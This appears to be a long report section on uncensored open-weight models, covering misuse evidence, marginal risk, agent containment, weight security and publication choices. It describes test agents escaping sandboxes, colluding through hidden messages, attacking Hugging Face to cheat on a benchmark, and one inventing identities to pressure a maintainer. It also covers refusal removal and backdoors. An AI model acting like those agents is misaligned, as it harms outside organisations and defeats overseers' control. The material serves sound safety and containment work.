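The number of models on Hugging Face with refusals removed by one popular method grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that anyone with an internet connection and a cheap laptop can now do work that once needed a senior specialist.

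The tenfold rise shows that making these models has become easier and that more people want to make or try them, but not that ten times as many people use them. A hobbyist who publishes one modified model in four sizes, each in five compressed formats, can add 20 entries to the site in an afternoon. Perhaps nobody will download most of them, and a single well-made one might have more users than the other 19 together.

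Different ways of counting also give different totals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 3,471 original models across all methods, far fewer than the 6,000 listed for one method alone. Both figures omit models that their makers never uploaded, and a careful criminal has little reason to upload one.

Download counts would be a better measure, but they include automated copying and don't show what people do with the models. People run these models on their own machines, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see the requests. Someone may use an uncensored model to write a violent novel, test a company's defences or threaten a former partner, and all three would look the same in the counts. Hugging Face could limit access to models built for harmful purposes, but that would not show how people use the copies they already have.

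### Crimes, forum talk and demonstrations

Much of the public evidence of misuse comes from online posts. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that tracks extremist groups. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended software that removes refusals. These posts show that extremists and criminals are interested in uncensored models. But the person in the chat room may have been boasting, and nobody has shown that the forum user followed the advice or made any scam calls.

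In April 2026, a research group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security showed uncensored models to members of Congress, one of whom called it frightening how readily available the material was. The event proved that the models exist and will answer, but it could not show how often anyone uses them to hurt people. Epoch AI's work on Firefox can't show that either, since no real user lost any files.

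Samuel Hunter, a scientist in the group that gave the demonstration, worries less about the information uncensored models provide than about the encouragement they give. He described them cheerfully praising the idea of building a bomb, and pointed out that a lonely person might have nobody else to talk to. If he is right, encouragement can be dangerous even when a model's answers are wrong, so testing only their accuracy will miss part of the danger.

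Documented attacks are rarer, and often don't involve an uncensored open-weight model. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, and the brief report does not name the model or mention whether anyone had removed its refusals. It therefore does not establish that the attackers used an uncensored model.

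The best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two Anthropic reports of attackers using the company's tools through several stages of an intrusion. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. If the attackers had run GLM-5.2 on a private server, no AI company would have had a record of their requests. Closed models will therefore appear more often in the public record even if criminals use open ones just as much.

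### Was it right to release the weights?

Lermen and colleagues warned in 2023 that releasing weights is irreversible, and their warning has become more urgent as models have improved. AISI calls the release of a highly capable hacking model a "persistent and irreversible risk". Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

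Saxe gives the most concrete account of how that might happen. He describes organised cybercrime as an economy of specialists, including people who sell access to hacked networks and people who move the money. No single task holds this economy back, so a model that is somewhat useful for every task could matter more than one that is excellent at writing exploits. Private agents could let a few people run many break-ins at once, with no provider watching. His forecast assumes that criminal organisations will adopt the technology well.

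Nathan Lambert, who tracks the use of open models, objects in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026) that no serious attacks have been publicly attributed to these models. Earlier reporting partly supports him. In June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described fears that GLM-5.2 would make attacks cheaper, but also reported that the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks until then were not very good.

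How much the silence proves depends on how often investigators can identify the model behind an attack. If there have been *n* serious attacks with open models and investigators identify the model in a share *d* of them, the chance that the public record contains none is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

Suppose investigators can identify the model used in only 5% of attacks, since finished code rarely shows which model wrote it. If there had been 20 attacks, the chance of an empty record would be 36%, so finding no recorded attacks would be only slight evidence against that number. With 100 attacks, the chance would be 0.6%. Lambert's observation is therefore fair evidence against a large wave of serious attacks, but weak evidence against a small number of them. The invented 5% also assumes that investigators have finished and published their work, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks when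 Lambert wrote.

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do, is a more useful test of both positions. The fact that a release is irreversible matters only if the release adds risk. Nobody can recall Llama 2 either, but withdrawing it now would achieve almost nothing because anyone could use a better model. GLM-5.3's release in August did add risk. The best earlier open models could partly develop an exploit for a hardened program but seldom finished one, and the closed models that could finish had stronger safeguards or were available only to approved users.

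CAISI switched off the filters around closed models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. An attacker may therefore find GLM-5.3 more useful than Claude Mythos 5, even though it is weaker, because it will do what they ask. The official estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months doesn't reflect this difference. For some attackers, an open model may already be the best one available.

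The added risk also depends on the attacker. A government's hacking unit could already find flaws on its own and exploit the patch gap in a browser, so GLM-5.3 mainly speeds up its work. Someone with no technical background might still struggle to set up the model and use what it produces. The people who gain the most are probably those in between, such as a small criminal group that can run servers but has no one who can write a browser exploit.

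GLM-5.3's marginal risk has already begun to shrink. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 November, according to People's Daily. Ament and colleagues had written in October that early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Removing every copy of GLM-5.3 would now do less good than in September. But by this reasoning, any release that another developer soon overtakes would be excusable. Wallace and colleagues pointed out this weakness when they warned against judging releases by marginal risk alone.

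### Defenders and concentrated power

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. These are real benefits if the numbers are right, but Z.ai found the flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and it could have kept scanning other people's code without publishing the weights. Anthropic similarly gave selected defenders access to a closed model, Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws.

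Open weights are most useful to defenders who can't get into vetted access programmes or whose requests a closed model refuses. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a closed model refused its requests during its investigation of the breach by OpenAI's agents. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on the few companies that control closed models. Wider vetted access could meet part of that need, but the same companies would still decide who counts as a defender.

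Neither side has measured the balance between attack and defence. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about it, and their project helped both attackers and defenders. It showed how to attack Firefox users cheaply, and it led Mozilla to fix an unpublished flaw. Defenders have an advantage because one fix can protect every user who installs it, but attackers can still target users who haven't, and small organisations are often slow to update.

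Some supporters of unrestricted models are more concerned with who holds power than with security. A programmer who makes software for removing refusals told Michigan Public that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make the existing power structure permanent. He compared AI to a search engine, which criminals will use along with everyone else. The comparison fits a model that retrieves facts, but not one that spends two days working out how to break into a browser.

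The worry about power is serious, because OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may use their most capable hacking models, but it is a better argument for publishing weights than for removing refusals. Researchers and small companies get most of their independence from being able to run a model that nobody can withdraw. Andrew Ng's team apparently had that independence using models as their developers released them, as did Epoch AI's researchers, who found no refusals to remove. Uncensored versions help people whose legitimate work a released model still refuses, such as a police force that wants to simulate a terrorist plot. Far fewer people need this than benefit from open weights in general, and any developer who publishes weights serves both groups and anyone else who downloads them.

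## How can researchers run unrestricted models safely?

A model that only returns text to a researcher can't break into anything, even if it rarely refuses, but the same model can run commands when it is placed in a scaffold. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people. All three had left out some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. None of these agents ran on an uncensored open-weight model, but anyone who puts such a model in a scaffold has only the protections they build themselves.

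### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, in which models try to write working exploits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no direct internet connection but got online through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to leave each other messages, although each was supposed to work alone. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible for most of this, an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

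The agents were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and declined to join. Another stopped for the same reason but resumed when a second agent posted "GO".

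OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. When the package service failed under the load on 4 July, the responders didn't know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. The agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI began to investigate after an alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

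By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible. A language model that sorts security alerts had detected signs of the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

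Hugging Face's staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff instead ran Z.ai's ordinary release of the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The credentials in the logs never left the company.

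Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face's conclusion fits the evidence better, because one incident can show that filters obstruct a defender but not how many attackers they stop.

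Nobody has published the full cost of the Hugging Face hack. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*), some of which may have come from the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks, and its new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for some training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and the agents' complete records. On 27 July, Constantin (2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. OpenAI (2026) said in an update that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

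### Keeping an agent contained

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment, often a simulated machine, where an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts: which tools the agent has, whether it could break out onto the machine that hosts the sandbox, and what it can reach over a network. The model itself runs outside the sandbox, and the scaffold passes the model's commands into it. A container, which is a sealed-off part of an existing operating system, is enough for ordinary work. For high-risk tests, AISI provides virtual machines, which have their own operating systems and are harder to escape.

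Network access needs the most care. The simplest safe choice is to install everything the agent needs beforehand and run it without a connection. If the agent must download something, NVIDIA's red team considers it mandatory to block all traffic except to known, trusted destinations. OpenAI's experience shows that this can still fail if a permitted service has its own route to the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that high-risk work now gets neither direct nor indirect internet access, and that two independent layers of controls enforce these limits, so one flaw should no longer be enough to break them. A small team can't build all of that, but it can list every service its agent can reach and find out what each one can reach.

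Researchers also have to check that the block on internet access works. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. They mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

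Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, a pilot of 100 runs would have had a 0.4% chance of revealing the problem. A pilot without incidents is therefore poor evidence that a sandbox is secure. Trying to open an outside website from every machine in the test would probably have exposed the open connection, and it takes a few minutes.

The targets in a test should exist only for that test. In Anthropic's most serious case, a fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude got into the real company's database. Internet standards reserve domain names ending in ".test", so no real company can own one. The instructions should also state which systems the agent may access. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of this would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But instructions can't replace a network block, especially for a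 model like GLM-5.3, which repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a hacking challenge by seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access in its hacking tests, instead of allowing it by default.

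Both AISI and OpenAI connect the behavior to tasks that were, or seemed, impossible. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent couldn't succeed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. Still, researchers can easily check that each task has a legitimate solution and let the agent report when it is stuck.

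An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that choices about which tools an agent may use can contain or amplify its weaknesses. An agent that repairs a program needs a copy of the code and a way to run tests, but no email account or real passwords. Researchers should also keep their own details out of the sandbox. When AISI let an agent explore a sandbox with almost no outside access, the agent identified the organisation and inferred the operator's full name, partly from names left in the network settings.

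Logs prevent harm only if a person or program reads them in time. AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing strange outgoing traffic on 28 July, but the behavior had begun on 25 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight.

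OpenAI also has a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is specifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and it wants runs to end automatically if nobody responds. A small team can get much the same protection from a time limit and one person who can stop the agent from outside the sandbox without asking permission.

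Researchers who switch off a model's usual safeguards need this containment more than others do. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, models tried to compromise infrastructure up to 100 times less often when they had the instructions and scaffold that customers get.

### Theft of modified weights

How much protection modified weights need depends on what a thief would gain. A thief would gain almost nothing from a small Llama model that no longer refuses requests, because anyone can already download thousands of similar models. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained further in biology and cybersecurity needs stronger protection, because a thief would get the results of a skilled team's work without needing the data or the team.

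After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A smaller group can keep modified weights on one machine, give access only to named people and record every copy. Any partners with access need the same limits. In April 2026, a few outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced it, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

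Encrypting a model's weights protects them if a disk is stolen or a backup leaks, as long as the key stays secret. It does much less to protect a running model, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder on that computer may be able to copy them.

Encryption also makes deletion easier. Copies of a model tend to survive in backups, in cloud storage and on colleagues' laptops. If the team encrypted them all with one key, destroying every copy of that key makes them all unreadable. The team should also delete LoRA adapters, since anyone who has one can combine it with the public original model. A record of each file's hash lets the team recognise an unaltered copy that has leaked.

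### Downloaded models from unknown sources

A researcher who downloads someone else's uncensored model avoids the work of modifying one but has to trust the person who made it. Files in the older pickle format can contain malicious code that runs as the file loads, while safetensors files hold only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. Tech Jack Solutions lists two pickle attacks on Hugging Face in May 2026 and recommends switching to safetensors. Some models also come with separate code, which common loading software runs only if the user permits it. Researchers should refuse permission unless they have read the code.

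A high download count does not mean a model is safe. In the same month, a fake version of an OpenAI model was downloaded 244,000 times in under 18 hours and stole passwords before Hugging Face removed it, according to a Decrypt story listed by Toolradar. Researchers can avoid most imitations by following a link from the developer's website.

Researchers can check a download by comparing its checksum, a hash of the file, with the one the developer published. If the two match, the file almost certainly arrived unaltered. A match doesn't show that the original was safe, since whoever made the fake OpenAI model could have published a correct checksum for it.

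None of these checks will find a backdoor, which is a behavior that someone has trained into the weights to appear only after a particular trigger. A coding model might write sound programs until a request names a certain bank, and then add a security flaw. Ordinary tests would miss this unless one of the prompts named the bank. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many people, any of whom could add a backdoor. The best precaution is for researchers to start from the developer's release and make the changes themselves. If they can't, they should run the model offline and treat any code it writes as untrusted.

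### People who read the output

Someone usually has to read what an uncensored model writes. Reading detailed violence or encouragement of suicide for hours can distress anyone, and racist abuse can be especially hard on a reader who belongs to the group it attacks. Researchers should describe the material before people agree to read it, keep sessions short and let anyone stop without giving a reason. Access to counselling is sensible for longer projects. An automatic grader can sort the replies first, so that people only have to read a random sample to catch its mistakes.

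Universities generally require an ethics committee to review research on people. A study that only counts a model's refusals may not need review, but one that recruits people to rate violent text probably does. It is safer to ask the committee than to guess. Agent studies can also involve people who never agreed to take part, as happened when AISI's agents contacted some. Reviewers should therefore check whether an agent could reach people outside the study, even if the researchers don't plan to recruit anyone.

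Some material is illegal to create for any purpose, including, in many countries, AI-generated sexual images of children. An ethics committee can't authorise a researcher to break the law. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images. In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception for testers it authorises, because even a child-protection group risked committing an offence by checking whether a model could produce them.

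Researchers without that kind of legal authority must not prompt a model for such material. Before the study, they should get legal advice on what to do if the model produces it anyway, since saving a copy as evidence may also be a crime.

### Licences and legal duties

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, but The Record predicted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the incident would raise questions about liability. In most countries it is a crime for a person to break into a computer, but it is less clear how those laws apply to an agent's unintended attack. Researchers would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty.

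Model licences differ in what they permit. Meta's licence for Llama 2 lets people modify and share the model, but its acceptable use policy prohibits activities such as work on weapons and malicious code, with no general exemption for safety research. The licence also forbids using Llama 2's output to improve any large language model except versions of Llama 2, so a researcher can't use its answers to train a Qwen model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out need separate permission from Meta.

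The MIT licence has none of these conditions. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the work if they keep the copyright and licence notice with it. Özcan and colleagues explain that licences of this kind mainly deal with copyright and redistribution and don't restrict particular uses. A use can still be illegal even if the licence allows it. GLM-5.2 carries the MIT licence, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. Researchers should check the licence of the exact version they download, because a developer can choose different terms for the next one.

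The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and summarise their training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently.

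Most research falls far below this threshold. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so someone fully retraining the 70B version would need roughly 670 billion more to reach a third of the original computing. Lermen and colleagues used far less for their fine-tuning. But the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, whose computing budget was in the same range as the cost of the original training, might cross the threshold.

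The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a team that later offers its modified model to the public can't assume the exemption still applies. A separate rule depends on how people use a system, regardless of the amount of computing. Under this rule, a school that turns a general chatbot into an exam-grading system may become the provider of a high-risk AI system, even if it hasn't fine-tuned anything.

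### A plan for a small study

Suppose two students want to know whether fine-tuning a chat model on cooking questions changes how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. They write 200 requests and choose an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They train five cooking versions with different seeds, then send each request to all five and to the original, which produces 1,200 replies. At half a minute each, one student could read them all in about ten hours.

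Later they test whether the cookery training has made the model worse as an agent. They put each version in a scaffold and ask it to repair ten short programs that they wrote and broke themselves. The table shows what each part of the study needs.

| Precaution | Counting refusals | Repairing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own download, safetensors format, matching checksum | Yes | Yes |
| Licence check | Yes | Yes |
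| Sandbox with no internet | No | Yes |
| Invented data and no real passwords | No | Yes |
| Time limit, saved log and someone able to stop the run | No | Yes |
| Encrypted weights and restricted access | No | No |
| Limits on reading disturbing material | No | No |
| Ethics review | Only if they recruit other people | Only if they recruit other people |

The first part needs no sandbox because the model has no tools and the students don't run anything it writes. They can leave the weights unencrypted because nobody could do much harm with a cookery model. Their training set has about a million tokens, far too few to make them providers under the EU guidelines.

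For the second part, the students use a container that holds only the ten programs and some made-up test data. Before the first run, one of them tests whether the container can reach an outside website. The students make sure every program can be repaired, tell the agent it may give up, and end each attempt after 15 minutes. The scaffold saves the log outside the container. A small model repairing toy programs is very unlikely to attack anyone, but it could easily delete the wrong files. AISI names accidental damage by agents as its main current reason for sandboxing.

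If the students replaced their 200 requests with harmful ones, they would need to limit what each person reads, consult an ethics committee, and securely store any answers that were both dangerous and correct.

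## What should researchers publish and what should they withhold?

Researchers who have modified a model and tested it safely still have to decide what to publish. They can release some parts of a study and withhold others. The parts differ greatly in how useful they are to other researchers and to people who want to cause harm.

| Part of the study | What another researcher gains | What someone with bad intent gains |
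|---|---|---|
| The finding | A reason to stop relying on a safeguard | A reason to try |
| The general idea | A starting point for explanations and defences | A direction, with the details still to work out |
| The test questions | A way to compare other models | Usually little, unless a question contains a dangerous detail |
| The training data | The means to repeat the study exactly | Examples they would otherwise have to write or collect |
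| The code | A way to find mistakes and test new defences | Less need for time and skill |
| The modified weights | The changed model itself, to examine | A finished product that takes little skill to use |
| The harmful outputs | A check on the grading | Whatever the answers contain, if they are correct |

The students who fine-tuned a model on cooking could publish all seven, because nothing in their study is dangerous. They might still hold back some of their test questions, because questions posted online can end up in the training data of later models, and those models' scores on them then mean very little.

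### What four teams chose

When Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023, they published the basic idea, the cost and the results, which they thought were enough to convince people. They withheld the weights, the training data and the exact method, and offered their test questions on request. They acknowledged that they might still inspire imitators.

The researchers also printed sample replies, with a warning that these were disturbing. The samples showed that the model wrote fluent threats and abuse rather than garbled text, which a refusal count can't show. The threats would have taught an attacker nothing, but a reply to a question about suicide could have harmed a vulnerable reader. A short description of that reply would have been enough.

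OpenAI had more reason to withhold details, because its version of gpt-oss had extra training in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms and did not release the weights. They judged that the benefits of being open about the procedure outweighed the help it might give an attacker. SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence about the model, but other researchers can't examine it themselves.

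Dombrowski and colleagues released the software they used to measure the safety gap, along with 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, but not the answers. An open-weight model wrote the questions, so they probably reveal little that people couldn't already get from it. A more direct test would pair realistic questions with experts' answers, but the team knew of no such test and warned that publishing one could be a serious security risk. They suggest that other researchers write private question sets and run them through the public software.

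Hossain and colleagues also released their testing software, *TamperBench*. Testing whether safeguards survive tampering requires software that can tamper with them, so releases like this can help attackers as well as defenders.

### Repeating a test and copying an attack

Hossain and colleagues accepted that risk because they thought research on tamper resistance had a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Their work on a defence called CTRL shows why details matter. CTRL cut the accuracy of two Llama models on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, from roughly 40% to 8%. When the team trained on the same data mixture without the step that makes CTRL a defence, accuracy was just as poor, so the data or the training settings were probably to blame. If CTRL's designers had described their work only in general terms, other researchers might have blamed the defence for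 the lost accuracy and rejected a sound idea.

The team also tested five hardened models whose designers had published the weights. Publishing them was an easy decision because a model trained to resist tampering is little use to an attacker who could download the ordinary version. An uncensored model's weights are also useful for research, but they are the part of the study an attacker would most want.

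*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends asking whether a release only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit, by reducing the effort, expertise or resources needed. It treats overall results, scoring methods and edited examples as suitable for publication. More caution is due when an attack works on many systems, or on open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. By this standard, researchers can safely publish a refusal rate but generally not a set of modified weights. Code falls in between, and whether to release it depends on how much of it attackers already have.

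Some researchers withhold details only temporarily. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) used software flaws that were not yet public. The researchers reported the flaws privately and released anonymised results, but withheld the targets, the fixes, the exploit instructions and the full records of the agents' actions. They admit that this limits how well others can rerun the study. Their reason for secrecy should weaken as developers fix the flaws, whereas a model without refusals stays that way.

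Many researchers don't discuss misuse. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025) reviewed 71 papers on tools that write exploits and security tests, and only five mentioned possible misuse or other ethical concerns. The review recommends that researchers state the risks and, where they can, restrict their tools to test environments. Dombrowski and colleagues were careful about the answers to their questions, but their impact statement covers only the benefits they hoped for.

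Researchers who publish attack code may also have legal duties. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, has covered intrusion software since a 2013 amendment, and that an EU regulation does too. A team should check those rules before it shares such code abroad.

### Should a warning wait for a remedy?

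One reader of an online post about the Llama 2 work objected that it was wrong to publicise a danger without offering a solution. The reader had found the same weakness and kept quiet for that reason. Another reader's team planned to take its results to politicians in private. A commenter, apparently one of the post's authors, replied that somebody had to show clearly that current safety training doesn't survive fine-tuning, but was unsure whether anyone could build safety training that does.

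The objection makes sense for a flaw that somebody can fix. A researcher who finds a bug in a browser should tell the developer and allow time for a fix before publishing. But nobody can repair the copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded. A researcher who had waited since 2023 for a safeguard that withstands determined fine-tuning would still be waiting. Lermen and colleagues proposed instead that developers restrict the distribution of models whose behavior they can't limit.

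They also wanted to influence policy, which is hard to do with secret evidence. A politician who hears about a result in private can't easily find independent experts to check it, and voters can't judge whether a new law is justified. Public evidence also changes how companies test their models. Wallace and colleagues cited published work on removing refusals when explaining why testing only the released version of a model isn't enough.

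Attackers would soon have learned of the weakness even without publication. At least two readers of the post had already found it, and Yang's group had independently reached similar results at the same time. Withholding the exact method probably didn't delay attackers much either. By July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had built fine-tuning into their public software and cited Lermen's paper among the earlier work they drew on.

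Still, researchers can warn people without giving them instructions. Legislators need to know that removing the refusals was cheap and did little damage to the model, but they have no use for the training examples. The need to inform policy is therefore a good reason to publish the finding and the general idea, but not the data or weights.

### Is withholding pointless once similar models exist?

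Researchers often defend a release by pointing to something similar that is already public. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced a set of hacking tests and an agent to attempt them, describes its risk as similar to that of earlier releases, or possibly lower, because other agents and tests already existed. Lermen and colleagues likewise thought that a leak of their weights would pose a low risk of direct misuse, because other people had already published uncensored versions of Llama 2.

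What matters is the difference the release makes. Suppose that *N* people want to misuse a model of a certain ability. A share *q*₀ of them could get an equally useful model anyway, and the release would raise that share to *q*₁. The number of people it newly equips is

*N*(*q*₁ − *q*₀)

A release that lets 960 out of 1,000 people get a useful model equips only ten more people if 950 could already get one as good. If existing models are much weaker and only 50 people could get one as good, it equips 910 more.

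Whether existing uncensored models justify releasing another one depends on whether they are as useful as the new one. One of the public versions that Lermen and colleagues mentioned had 7 billion parameters, while their own largest model had 70 billion, and they had noticed that larger models gave better answers. OpenAI could point to uncensored versions of many models, but that would not have justified releasing the weights of a model it had given extra training in biology and cybersecurity.

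The existing models also have to be as easy to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Someone with a passing bad impulse might download a finished model but would be unlikely to learn how to make one.

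The argument works better for testing software. The packages from Dombrowski and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues mostly gather methods that other papers already described. An attacker with little skill would also find it easier to download a finished uncensored model than to run research code. Releasing these packages therefore probably adds little risk, and it gives researchers who design defences a common test.

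The existence of similar models also weakens the case for releasing another one. If a public model is adequate for other researchers' experiments, they need the new weights only to check the original team's results. And small added risks can accumulate, for example when developers release one slightly better model after another. *Cybench* acknowledges that releasing its framework may speed up the development of stronger hacking agents.

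### What Hugging Face allows

A researcher who publishes a modified model will probably put it on Hugging Face. The site's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to an archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. An uncensored model does not necessarily break these rules because, as Stokel-Walker points out, someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for attacks.

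In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, as did other people's models that were openly marketed for attacks. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed that model and not the others, but got no answer.

If Hugging Face judges a model's purpose by the uploader's description, an uploader can easily evade the rule by deleting the word "offensive" from the page without changing the weights. But that doesn't explain why models that were still advertised for attacks remained. The company may not have reviewed them, or it may distinguish between criminal attacks and the authorised attacks that security firms carry out to test their clients' systems.

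Enforcement has been weak for image tools too. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. When Transformer asked about other sexual deepfake tools, Hugging Face's head of communications replied that its team was always working to identify content that breaks its guidelines, including reported content (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

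According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Other people can then see the complaint and respond, but a detailed complaint could also draw attention to what the model can do. Anyone who reports a dangerous model should explain which rule it breaks without including its harmful answers.

Hugging Face could be more consistent with the powers it already has. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that the company can remove content, disable access to it and suspend accounts, and that it can extend moderation to other kinds of content as machine learning advances. The policy is dated April 2025, well before open models could write browser exploits as well as GLM-5.3 can. A clearer rule would state whether removing a model's refusals is acceptable in itself and what uploaders must do to limit misuse.

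People disagree about what that rule should be. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of models without safeguards outweigh the benefits, and notes that nobody controls a model after its release. The developer of a tool that removes refusals told Transformer that a model without them merely answers questions, and claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn and would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

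### Access on request

Legitimate research doesn't require an unrestricted download, because a team can share its data or weights only with people who request access. Hugging Face calls such models and datasets "gated". Its *Gated datasets* page says that applicants must share their username and email address, that the owner can ask for more information, and that access is granted to individuals, not to whole organisations. The page lists early sharing of research data as a common use.

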